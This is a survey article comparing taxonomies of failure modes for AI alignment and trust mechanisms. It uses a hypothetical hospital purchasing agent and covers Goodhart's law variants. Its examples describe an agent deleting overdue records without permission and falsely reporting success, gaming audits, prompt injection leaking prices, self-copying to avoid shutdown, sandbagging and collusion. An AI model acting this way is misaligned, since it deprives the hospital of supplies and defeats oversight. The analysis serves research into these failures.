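# Taxonomies of failure modes for value-alignment and trust mechanisms in AI systems

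## What counts as a failure of an alignment or trust mechanism?

An alignment mechanism is a method for making an AI system act on intended values. A trust mechanism is a method for deciding whom or what to rely on, and how far, such as an identity check, a reputation score, an audit, or a rule that a human must approve certain decisions. Both can fail by accident or because someone deliberately makes them fail, and researchers have proposed many taxonomies that sort these failures into classes on some stated principle.

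The most familiar alignment mechanism is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the language model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this relies on strong assumptions, including that the raters recognise good outputs and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

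The most useful definition of trust comes from computer engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), which set out a common vocabulary for the field, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", meaning that one system's working depends on another's and whoever is in charge has accepted that. Each trust mechanism supports only part of the decision to accept dependence. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) notes that an AI agent with a verified identity may still exaggerate its abilities, invent a performance history or manipulate its reputation. Some arrangements serve as both trust and alignment mechanisms. A manager who approves an AI system's work is deciding whether to rely on it, and if developers later train the system on those approvals, the approvals also become part of an alignment mechanism.

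### A purchasing agent

A hospital might use an AI agent for its routine buying. The agent searches an online marketplace, bargains with suppliers' AI agents and places orders. Its developer trained it with human feedback, and the hospital has given it written rules: buy the cheapest product that meets clinical standards, use only reliable suppliers, and ask a manager before spending more than $10,000. Each month the hospital scores the agent on its savings. An outside auditor checks a sample of the orders, and the marketplace shows a rating for every supplier, which it computes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that buyers leave after delivery. The training and the rules are alignment mechanisms. The audit and the ratings are trust mechanisms, because the hospital uses the audit to decide whether to keep relying on the agent, and the agent uses the ratings to decide which suppliers to rely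 on.

The hospital is invented, but researchers have built and tested markets much like this one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents for customers deal with AI agents for businesses. Every model tested strongly favored the first offer to arrive, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which AI buyers see sellers' ratings before they choose, then rate each transaction plus one or minus one.

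### Cause, failure and harm

Suppose a glove supplier pays for false reviews. Its rating rises, the agent orders from it, the gloves tear, and a nurse catches an infection. The failure is that the rating no longer reflects the quality of deliveries. The false reviews are the cause of that failure, and the infection is the harm that results.

Cheating, failure and harm can each occur without the others. A supplier's rating would be just as misleading if nobody had cheated and only delighted customers had left one. The misleading rating does no harm if a manager happens to reject the order. A fire at a glove factory can leave hospital wards short of gloves even though every mechanism worked. Avižienis and colleagues describe a similar chain in computers. A fault causes an error, meaning a wrong internal state, and the error may then cause a failure, though many errors never do. A failure is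 an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. A vulnerability, in their terms, is an internal fault that enables an external one to do damage. Here, the vulnerability might be that the marketplace lets people rate suppliers they have never bought from.

Under their definition, a service can fail either by breaking its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second kind of failure matters a great deal for AI. Suppose the agent buys ten years' worth of gloves because the unit price is lowest, and the latex perishes in the store room. An engineer who counted only broken rules would record no failure, even though the rules did not prevent a wasteful purchase. Alignment mechanisms usually face this problem, since nobody has a complete written statement of the intended values to check against. Pan, Hong and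 Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list the lack of an agreed definition of failure as their first challenge. They propose that a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning counts as a failure, while a system that notices its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a human has behaved reliably.

An adversary is any party, human or AI, that acts to make a mechanism fail or gains by exploiting its failure. The glove supplier is one. So is a supplier that did not create the agent's bias towards first offers but has noticed it and now answers every enquiry within a second. The purchasing agent itself would be one if it hid orders from the auditor. Most adversaries of a purchasing agent would intend only to make money, so this definition is broader than the usual one in risk analysis. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos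 et al., 2025) explains that threat modelling traces a path to harm when somebody specifically intends that harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, to anticipate failures. For each part of a system, they list its purpose, the ways it could stop serving that purpose, and the effects of each failure. They usually add the likely causes and how someone would notice the failure. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed the method in the 1940s and formally documented it in 1949. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) still did not apply to software. The current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers any combination of hardware, software and processes that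 include human action, which a hospital with a human auditor and an AI buyer would need.

A rough analysis of the purchasing agent might begin like this:

| Part and its job | Failure mode | Possible causes | Effect | How somebody might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules: keep orders within what the hospital wants | The agent follows the wording and misses the purpose | The rules never covered the case; "reliable" has come to include more and more suppliers | Orders that the hospital would have refused | A manager reads past orders with the purpose in mind |
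| Auditor: find bad orders | Bad orders pass | The auditor needs the developer's business; the agent can predict which orders the auditor will sample | The hospital goes on relying on a bad buyer | Another auditor, with no ties to the developer, rechecks the orders |
| Supplier ratings: show who delivers well | A high rating no longer goes with good deliveries | False reviews; only happy buyers leave ratings | Poor goods on the wards | The hospital compares ratings with its own delivery records |

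NASA's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) has analysts record a failure's effects on the part itself, on the next level up, and on the whole system. A misleading rating is a failure of the rating system and a cause of the agent's bad order, which in turn causes trouble on the ward. Two people who disagree about whether something was "the cause" or "the failure" may be looking at different levels.

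To decide what to fix first, analysts often score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores into a risk priority number. On scales of 1 to 5, false reviews might get 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, and a mistyped quantity, which the delivery driver would spot, 3 × 4 × 1 = 12. The calculation is crude because it gives a rare disaster (5 × 1 × 4) and a constant nuisance (1 × 5 × 4) the same score of 20. The 2018 standard also offers other ways to calculate the number and a method that uses a matrix instead.

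Touzet and colleagues give an example entry for an alignment mechanism, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a system appears to share its trainers' aims while it pursues others. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody asked for. They rate the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. The Department of Defense used the term "undetectable failure" for the limiting case, in which the operator has no way to discover the failure.

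The term "failure mode" has different meanings in different fields. NASA uses it for the manner or observable state of a failure. Dung and Mai use it for a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Their list includes companies' unwillingness to accept the costs of safety, which a NASA engineer would more likely call a cause. Both usages are common in writing on AI.

FMEA has limits that matter for alignment and trust. It divides a system into parts and examines the effects of single failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that some properties emerge only from the way parts interact. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician accepts it, yet no part appears to have failed in isolation. They still use FMEA,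 but extend it with entries for networks of agents. Adversaries are also difficult to account for, because the likelihood score treats failure as something that happens at a certain rate, while attackers adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where the first hundred failed attempts inform the next one, so a model of independent attempts underestimates the risk.

### What a taxonomy needs

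A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the failures of one system, so another hospital with a different agent would have to start again, whereas a taxonomy is supposed to apply across systems. In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) wanted a taxonomy's categories to be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable, acceptable to the field and useful. They found that plain lists of attack types don't meet these criteria, because the types overlap (a virus may contain a logic bomb) and real attackers combine several. They also conceded that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fail to meet some of the criteria.

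A taxonomy of alignment and trust failures needs clear boundaries, wide coverage, agreement between users, and a link from each class to a remedy. Reading the definitions is not enough to tell whether a taxonomy meets these requirements. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) adopts criteria under which mutual exclusiveness shows only when people try to classify actual cases.

Such trials are small where they exist. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in the measurement of AI systems into six classes. An engineer at Meta used the class definitions to classify 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels, and agreed with the author on all 20. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, corrects for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance, here 0.21. Full agreement gives κ = 1.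 This result is encouraging, but two people who agree on 90 per cent of cases in the long run would still match on 20 in a row about one time in eight, and one of these two raters had written the definitions. The four incidents that the engineer marked as ambiguous are more informative. In two of them, an AI system had invented legal advice or citations, so the incident fitted one class by its mechanism (model hallucination) and another by its consequence (legal liability).

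Sorting failures by consequence may produce clear categories that are of little help with repairs. "The hospital overspent" would cover false reviews, a badly drafted rule and a compromised auditor, which all need different fixes. Sorting by behaviour has a milder form of the same problem. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sorts misalignment by what the model does, such as flattering the user or deliberately underperforming in tests. This helps evaluators know what to look for, but is less useful for working out which safeguard failed to stop the behaviour.

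### Five classes of failure

The alternative is to sort by the route along which a mechanism goes wrong. Five routes have attracted sustained study.

One kind of failure is optimisation against a measure. The hospital wants good supplies at a fair price, and it uses monthly savings as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for that goal. An agent under pressure to increase savings may buy thinner gloves that the wards use up twice as fast. Sellers can also exploit the agent's own proxies. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a seller's AI agent could gain substantial market share among AI buyers by making minor changes to product descriptions.

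Drift is a more gradual failure. In January, the agent counts a supplier as reliable after three years of good deliveries. By autumn, after a series of small exceptions, a single delivery is enough. This is semantic drift, because the rule's meaning has changed while its wording has stayed the same. If the agent instead comes to give saving money more weight than keeping shelves full, that is value drift, whether or not any rule has changed its meaning. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a form of drift in which an agent gradually departs from its initial instructions over a long session, especially under adversarial conditions.

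Capture occurs when an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees because they influence its funding, information, staff or criteria. The hospital's auditor would be at risk of capture if the agent's developer were also the auditor's largest client and chose which logs it could see. A self-reference failure arises because a check applies to itself, or because the system being checked reasons about the check. For example, the auditor might review orders with a copy of the model that placed them, or the agent might work out which orders the auditor will sample and follow the rules only for those.

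The remaining class of failures requires several agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that agents which appear aligned in isolation may come to collude through communication and repeated dealings, cooperating in ways that the people relying on them did not want. For example, the suppliers' agents might all settle on a high price for gloves. This class also includes attacks on trust between agents, such as the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A supplier might open two hundred buyer accounts and use them to praise itself.

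Research on these failures comes from different fields: mainly statistics and economics for measures, machine learning for drift, political economy for capture, logic for self-reference, and computer security for false identities. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, connected some of them by treating several failures between agents as close relatives of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. But no standard taxonomy appears to include all five classes. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, places most alignment failures under reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, or goal misgeneralisation, in which a system carries into new situations a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues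 (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, complain that research is split between communities and offer a unified taxonomy. It includes gaming of specifications and value drift but has no class for a captured overseer or for a check that applies to itself.

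## By what properties do published taxonomies sort AI failures?

There are many taxonomies of AI failure, but most are incomplete. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT database of risks listed in other taxonomies and frameworks. The database's March 2026 edition draws on 74 frameworks. On average, each covers eight of the database's 24 kinds of hazard and harm, and only 7 per cent have a category for risks that arise between AI agents.

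General taxonomies differ mainly in the property they sort by. It may be the origin and timing of a failure, the people responsible for it, its stage in the chain from cause to harm, or the behaviour that an observer would see. Two failures that differ in one of these respects may be identical in another, so each taxonomy keeps apart some cases that the others merge. (Narrower schemes divide up a single kind of failure. Examples are the variants of Goodhart's law, the Cooperative AI Foundation's scheme for groups of agents, Microsoft's taxonomy of attacks on agents, and MAST, which covers teams of language-model agents.)

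### Origin and timing

What made the system dangerous, and did it happen before or after deployment? Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, built a grid from these two questions. The cause may be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the system's surroundings, or a change that the system makes to itself. His examples include these:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
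|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A tester sabotages the code | A hacker reverses the sign of the goal, so a system for curing cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Designers choose goals that don't match human values | A user gives a badly thought-out command |
| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI system from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops goals of its own | A system passes every test for years while it waits to take over |

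The grid is good at separating attacks from accidents, which matters for defence because testing can catch a mistake before release but does little about a developer who wants a dangerous system. Yampolskiy considers deliberate design the hardest danger to defend against, because someone building a harmful system on purpose can include every other type of flaw in it. Knowing when a failure began also narrows the search for its cause. If the hospital's purchasing agent has favoured first offers since the day it arrived, the hospital should ask the developer about its training, but if the habit began in March, the hospital should find out what changed then.

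Some cells contain very different cases. Besides the system that bides its time, the bottom right cell includes IBM's Watson, which learned to swear from bad data, and groups of AI systems that are each safe alone but dangerous together. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems would fit several categories, and that the line between the two stages is "very blurry" for a system that improves itself. The line is now blurry for ordinary systems too, since developers often deploy, monitor, retrain and update their models in a continuous cycle, as Slattery and colleagues note.

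Another weakness is that the causes are not all of one kind. "On purpose" and "by mistake" describe what people intended, while "independently" identifies the AI system as the source. That leaves nowhere to record whether an AI system expected the result of its own action. Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's grid, tried it on a sample of risks from their database, and revised it over three rounds until the categories were stable. Their Causal Taxonomy records the entity and the intent separately:

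| Variable | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The database holds 1,725 risks, 1,480 of them described in enough detail to code. The total keeps growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 new risk categories from nine more frameworks. The percentages show what people have written about, not how often each kind of failure happens. The low figure for risks before deployment may mean that such risks are rare, or that few people have looked for them.

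The Causal Taxonomy records who did what and whether they expected the outcome, but not how the failure came about. A supplier who buys false reviews and an auditor who goes easy on an important client would get the same code (human, intentional, after deployment), although identity checks on reviewers would do nothing about the auditor. The "other" category for entity also oddly groups risks whose source the original writer left vague with risks that arise from interaction between people and AI systems. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks emerge from such interaction and that assigning them to one side is a simplification. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

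### Responsibility

Yampolskiy's grid depends on a system's creators having shared one intention. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, object that there may be no such intention when several systems interact and their builders had different objectives. They sort by accountability instead, using a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis. An engineer puts the event to avoid at the root of a tree and splits it into branches with a series of tests. If the answers to each test cover every possibility, every case falls under some branch.

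The root of their tree is societal-scale harm from AI technology. They include harm to individuals or groups if it is widespread enough. From there, an analyst works through five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". A leak from a laboratory would belong here, and so would an open-source product that turned out to be surprisingly addictive.
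3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, in which creators pursue profit or influence and knowingly let harm happen as a side effect.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

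Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. They describe Type 1 as a hedge. The other five types all refer to a creator's intentions, so without Type 1, a case with no identifiable creator would not fit any type.

This makes the tree exhaustive by construction, though Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. For example, sorting failures by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their own tree is more useful, particularly for a regulator, because it separates cases that call for different responses. A regulator would treat a company that knew its product was dangerous differently from one that had no idea anyone would use it, and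 neither approach would help much when many companies each contributed a little to the harm.

The tree's questions can be hard to answer in practice, because an investigator may have no way to learn whether a system's creators expected a substantial risk. The tree also gives little information about the technical failure. A system that exploited a badly chosen measure and a system whose values drifted could both be Type 3, though an engineer would repair them quite differently. The tree doesn't always identify the adversary either. Its questions, as worded, concern the creators' intentions, so an outsider's attack on a well-meant product would count as Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the creators had expected. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies ways in which AI might kill everyone, adds that TASRA does not distinguish cases by whether,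 or how many, humans took part in causing the catastrophe.

### Stage in the causal chain

Lists of risks to AI agents often include both "prompt injection", which means planting text that a model mistakes for an instruction, and "unauthorised access". *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that the two do not belong in the same list, because prompt injection is a source of trouble and unauthorised access is something that happens later. An attacker may well use prompt injection to gain unauthorised access, and the case then fits both entries.

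AgentDoG therefore labels each case with a risk source, a failure mode and a real-world harm. These correspond roughly to the columns for cause, failure mode and effect in an FMEA. Suppose the purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page, finds hidden text telling it to email the supplier a rival's confidential prices, and obeys. The source is indirect prompt injection, the failure mode is unauthorised disclosure of information, and the harm is to confidentiality. If the agent had sent the prices because it misunderstood its manager, only the source label would change.

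The stages are harder to keep apart than this example suggests. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a form of agent behaviour a page later. Sources and failure modes also overlap when the trouble begins inside the agent. Internal sources include flawed reasoning and choosing the wrong tool, and failure modes include flawed reasoning and improper tool use, so in such cases the source label adds almost nothing to the failure mode.

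The latest version of the taxonomy, published in November in *AgentDoG2* (2026), covers longer tasks in which a failure may occur many steps after its cause. It has 18 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms, compared with 8 sources and 10 harms in January. Its most important rule is that annotators must base every failure mode on observable actions, tool calls or outputs, never on an inferred motive. For example, they can label an agent as evading oversight only if they see it edit a protected log, open off-limits grading files, or visibly adapt its violations to signs of monitoring.

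When a case could fit several labels, annotators choose one primary label at each stage. For the source, they choose the earliest confirmed point at which risk entered the task. For the failure mode, they choose the first substantive violation and describe it as specifically as they can. For the harm, they look at what the action directly affected. They record separately whether the action went through and whether any harm followed, so a blocked attempt can still count as a failure. If an agent spots a planted instruction and refuses it, the case keeps its source label but gets no label for failure mode or harm. Omissions also count as failures, such as when an agent creates a temporary link to a shared file and never revokes it after finishing the job.

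Three annotators checked these labels on 1,000 task records, which averaged 49 tool calls each. The final labels matched the original ones in 93.1 per cent of cases for the source, 92.7 per cent for the failure mode and 95.8 per cent for the harm. These figures show how often the review kept an existing label, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between people who labelled the records from scratch. *AgentDoG2* generated the records by choosing a source and a failure mode and then simulating a task to match, so they probably fit the categories better than real incidents would.

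Leaving out motives makes labelling more consistent, but it merges some cases that a developer would want to separate. An agent that copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down gets the same failure mode as one that makes an unauthorised copy while trying to be helpful. The source label may recover part of the difference, since annotators can use it to record that the agent had just learned it would be replaced. Annotators also look only at what happened during an agent's task, which is a larger gap for trust mechanisms. They can label an agent's tampering with an audit log, but they have no label for an auditor's conflict of interest, such as having the agent's developer as its largest client.

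Separating the stages also lets researchers study how they are connected. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) did this for ordinary software bugs in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source projects, analysed a sample of 385, and built separate taxonomies of fault types, symptoms and root causes. They then calculated how often bugs in one category also fell into another. They found that failed authentication requests were strongly associated with faulty code for renewing expired credentials, so a developer who sees that symptom knows where to look first. Shah and colleagues note that these associations do not prove causation. Bug reports also cover only problems that somebody noticed. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 83.8 per cent said the taxonomy covered the faults they had met, although some suggested adding problems of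 coordination between agents.

### Observed behaviour

Testers can often see what a model does but not why. A list of behaviours suits this situation, and *Alignment Forecasting* uses one with 16 entries, mostly from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI. Five concern the treatment of users: flattering them (sycophancy), encouraging delusions, fostering emotional dependence, helping with dangerous requests, and refusing harmless ones. Three concern honesty: deception, hallucination, and concealing uncertainty. Another five concern control: resisting shutdown, seeking power, subverting oversight, bypassing operational constraints, and taking risky actions without permission. The remaining three are reward hacking, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), and sabotage of the user's work.

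*Alignment Forecasting* measures each behaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions that have exactly one bad answer. In one question about reward hacking, a student asks for advice on a research paper and says they will judge it by the number of relevant references. The bad answer recommends adding many references whether or not they are relevant. A list of behaviours like this is practical because a tester can apply it without access to the model's training data or internal workings. It also separates failures when reducing one may increase another. Training a model to refuse more often, for example, may make it help with fewer dangerous requests but refuse more harmless ones, and a single score for "misalignment" could hide that trade-off.

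The list does not show which behaviours share a cause. When *Alignment Forecasting* fine-tuned the language model GPT-4.1 on data with one narrow flaw, such as flattering business advice, the matching behaviour usually increased most, but others increased too. Across datasets, the number of behaviours that increased correlated at 0.79 with a score for how strongly the data pushed towards any kind of misbehaviour. Earlier research attributes this spread to the model taking on a generally misaligned persona. If that is right, a developer who sees six bad behaviours may need to fix only one problem.

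Multiple-choice answers are only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. *Alignment Forecasting* used its predictions to remove suspicious examples from real training data. The models then usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear.

Some of the 16 labels also can't be applied just by observing the model's behavior. A model that performs badly is sandbagging only if it does so deliberately, and a false statement might be deception or hallucination depending on what the model internally represented as true. *AgentDoG2* puts false, hallucinated and misleading information under one failure mode, which is easier to apply, but a developer would still have to find out whether the model was lying or mistaken.

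### One deletion under all four properties

Suppose the hospital's manager tells the purchasing agent that it will have failed its task unless its list shows no more than ten overdue deliveries by Friday. On Thursday night there are thirty. The agent writes in its plan that only the number on the list matters, and deletes twenty records without permission. It then reports that it has met the target, although the wards are still waiting for the supplies and nobody is chasing them.

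| Sorting property | Taxonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and timing | Yampolskiy | By mistake, after deployment |
| Origin and timing | Slattery and colleagues | AI, intentional, after deployment |
| Responsibility | Critch and Russell | Outside the tree, or Type 3 if the harm is widespread |
| Stage in the causal chain | *AgentDoG2* | Source: distorted criteria and incentives. Failure mode: substitution of the goal or criterion. Harm: damage to the integrity of data |
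| Observed behaviour | *Alignment Forecasting* | Reward hacking, risky action without permission, and deception |

The first two rows differ because one records the manager's mistake in giving a careless command, while the other records the agent's intention, in the limited sense that it expected the deletions to achieve its goal. A coder who treated the manager as the cause would record "human, unintentional" instead, and the Causal Taxonomy has no rule that excludes this reading. The classification in Yampolskiy's grid is also open to dispute, because the mistake happened before deployment if training had already left the agent inclined to satisfy targets by any available means.

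One hospital's missing supplies are not a societal-scale harm, so Critch and Russell's tree does not apply. It would apply if the developer had sold the same agent to thousands of hospitals and a national shortage followed. That case would be Type 3 if the developer had expected its product to change healthcare but foreseen no serious risk. If an internal email surfaced in which engineers had warned of this problem, the case would move to Type 4, even though the agent had behaved the same way.

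The result under *AgentDoG2* depends on what the record shows. The agent's written plan is evidence that it replaced its real task with a number on a list before it deleted anything. Without that plan, the first visible violation would be the deletions, which belong under a different failure mode, destructive changes beyond the agent's authority. If a permission check had blocked the deletions, the failure would still count, but there would be no harm to label. The behaviour list has no rule for choosing among labels, so all three behaviours apply. A fourth, subverting oversight, would apply if the agent had deleted the records to keep them from the auditor.

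Syed and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent deletes active files because their names match the word "old". They class this as misinterpreting an instruction, which they list separately from specification gaming, their term for satisfying a measure while violating its intent. This agent and the purchasing agent both destroy records that somebody needed, and a rule requiring human approval for deletions could stop either of them. A better target for overdue deliveries would help only with the purchasing agent.

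## How does a measure of good behaviour fail when something optimises against it?

When the purchasing agent deleted overdue deliveries to meet its target, the length of the list no longer showed how many wards were waiting. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." which is now known as Goodhart's law. In the hospital, the regularity was that a short list went with well-stocked wards, and the pressure was the manager's target.

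*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands an earlier scheme of Garrabrant's and distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, somebody has a goal they cannot observe directly and acts on a proxy instead. In the regressional and extremal mechanisms, they only select options that score high on the proxy. The causal mechanism requires them to change something in the world, and the adversarial mechanism requires another agent with different goals. The mechanisms often occur together.

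### Regressional: the score contains noise

Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a hospital scores suppliers on a trial order. The score U is the supplier's true value V plus noise N, such as a lucky batch. A supplier with a very high score is probably good and probably also lucky.

If V and N are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected true value of a supplier with score U is

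E[V | U] = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(N)).

If the true value V and the noise N have equal variances, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, because V and N then have identical distributions and contribute equally to the score on average. If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would predict a true value of only 1.

The same thing happens in best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Part of the winning answer's score comes from the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a version of the formula above in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and point out that true quality would always rise with the score if this were the only problem. The hospital should therefore still choose the supplier with the highest score, but expect it to do less well than its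 score suggests. A more accurate measure would shrink the gap between score and true quality, but any inexact measure would leave some gap.

This result depends on the noise being normally distributed. If a clerk occasionally adds a zero to a score, the top score in a long list is probably a typing error and reveals little about the gloves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter. With normal noise, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the correlation can become negative, and stricter selection then does harm. The paper estimates that in such cases, even with an overall correlation of 0.99, choosing fewer than the top 14 per cent could be counterproductive.

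Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that dependence between the two does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare.

### Extremal: the old relationship stops holding

Strong selection can also push a system into conditions where the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this may happen because the model behind the proxy was a simplification that was accurate only over the usual range, or because the world works differently at the extremes. Unit price was a sensible guide for the purchasing agent when it bought a month's gloves at a time, but not when it bought ten years' worth.

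Gao and colleagues measured this kind of failure in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small models and watched the large model's score. It rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve

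R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for selections from up to 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart with normal noise never makes true quality decline, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, longer answers might always be better in a reward model's training data, so the model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping.

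Developers can collect fresh human ratings during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that this reduces the losses from extremal Goodhart but does not change those from regressional Goodhart.

### Causal: moving the measure doesn't move the goal

A proxy may correlate with a goal without causing it. Someone who acts on the proxy breaks that correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways to do this: intervening on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, intervening on a link between them, or setting the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching.

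Answer length can also illustrate causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues use the term when optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant define it more narrowly, as requiring an intervention. Training a model to pad its answers is an intervention, so it counts as causal. Picking the longest of several finished answers is only selection, and under their scheme an overlooked shared cause then makes regressional or extremal errors worse.

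*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Training increased the mentions, OpenAI used the resulting answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. These mentions did not make answers nerdier in the intended sense. Developers can catch this kind of mistake in a small trial if they raise the proxy on its own and check whether the goal improves.

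### Adversarial: somebody else chooses the noise

In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two kinds. In the first, the agent knows which measure somebody will use and ensures that the options that score well also serve its own goals. In the second, the person using the measure creates the problem by rewarding high scores. They call this the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

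An adversary changes the regression calculation a great deal. Suppose V and N both have a variance of 1, and the hospital shortlists every supplier that scores at least 4. One supplier in a hundred can buy whatever score it needs, and these cheats are otherwise average. Out of 100,000 suppliers, about 230 honest ones reach the shortlist, with a mean true value of about 2.2. All 1,000 cheats also reach it, with a mean true value of 0, which brings the mean for the whole shortlist down to about 0.4.

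The hospital might respond by raising the bar to 5. Only about 20 honest suppliers now qualify, while the cheats buy a few more reviews and stay on the shortlist, so the mean falls to about 0.05. The higher bar makes the shortlist worse, though it would have improved it without an adversary.

Cheating usually has some downside for the cheater, and then the damage may be correctable. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a scoring formula and agents who then falsify the data that go into it. Suppose a score rises by b for each unit of some input, and falsifying the input by a units is as bad for the agent as losing ca²/2 points. The agent's best choice is a = b/c, which inflates its score by b²/c. With b = 2 and c = 1, every agent adds 2 units and gains 4 points. The statistician can anticipate this, subtract 4 from everyone,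 and predict as accurately as before. The agents still have to falsify their data, which is as bad for each of them as losing 2 points, because an honest agent would have 4 points subtracted too.

The correction works because every agent has the same costs. Hennessy and Goodhart cite earlier research by Frankel and Kartik, which found that differences between agents can make the bias impossible to eliminate. The hospital has this problem, because subtracting a fixed amount from every score would punish the honest 99 per cent for what the other 1 per cent do.

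### Reward hacking in current models

The term "reward hacking" describes a result, a high score without the intended work, and more than one of the four variants can produce it. A model that pads its answers because training favoured length may have no representation of the score. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but current models can.

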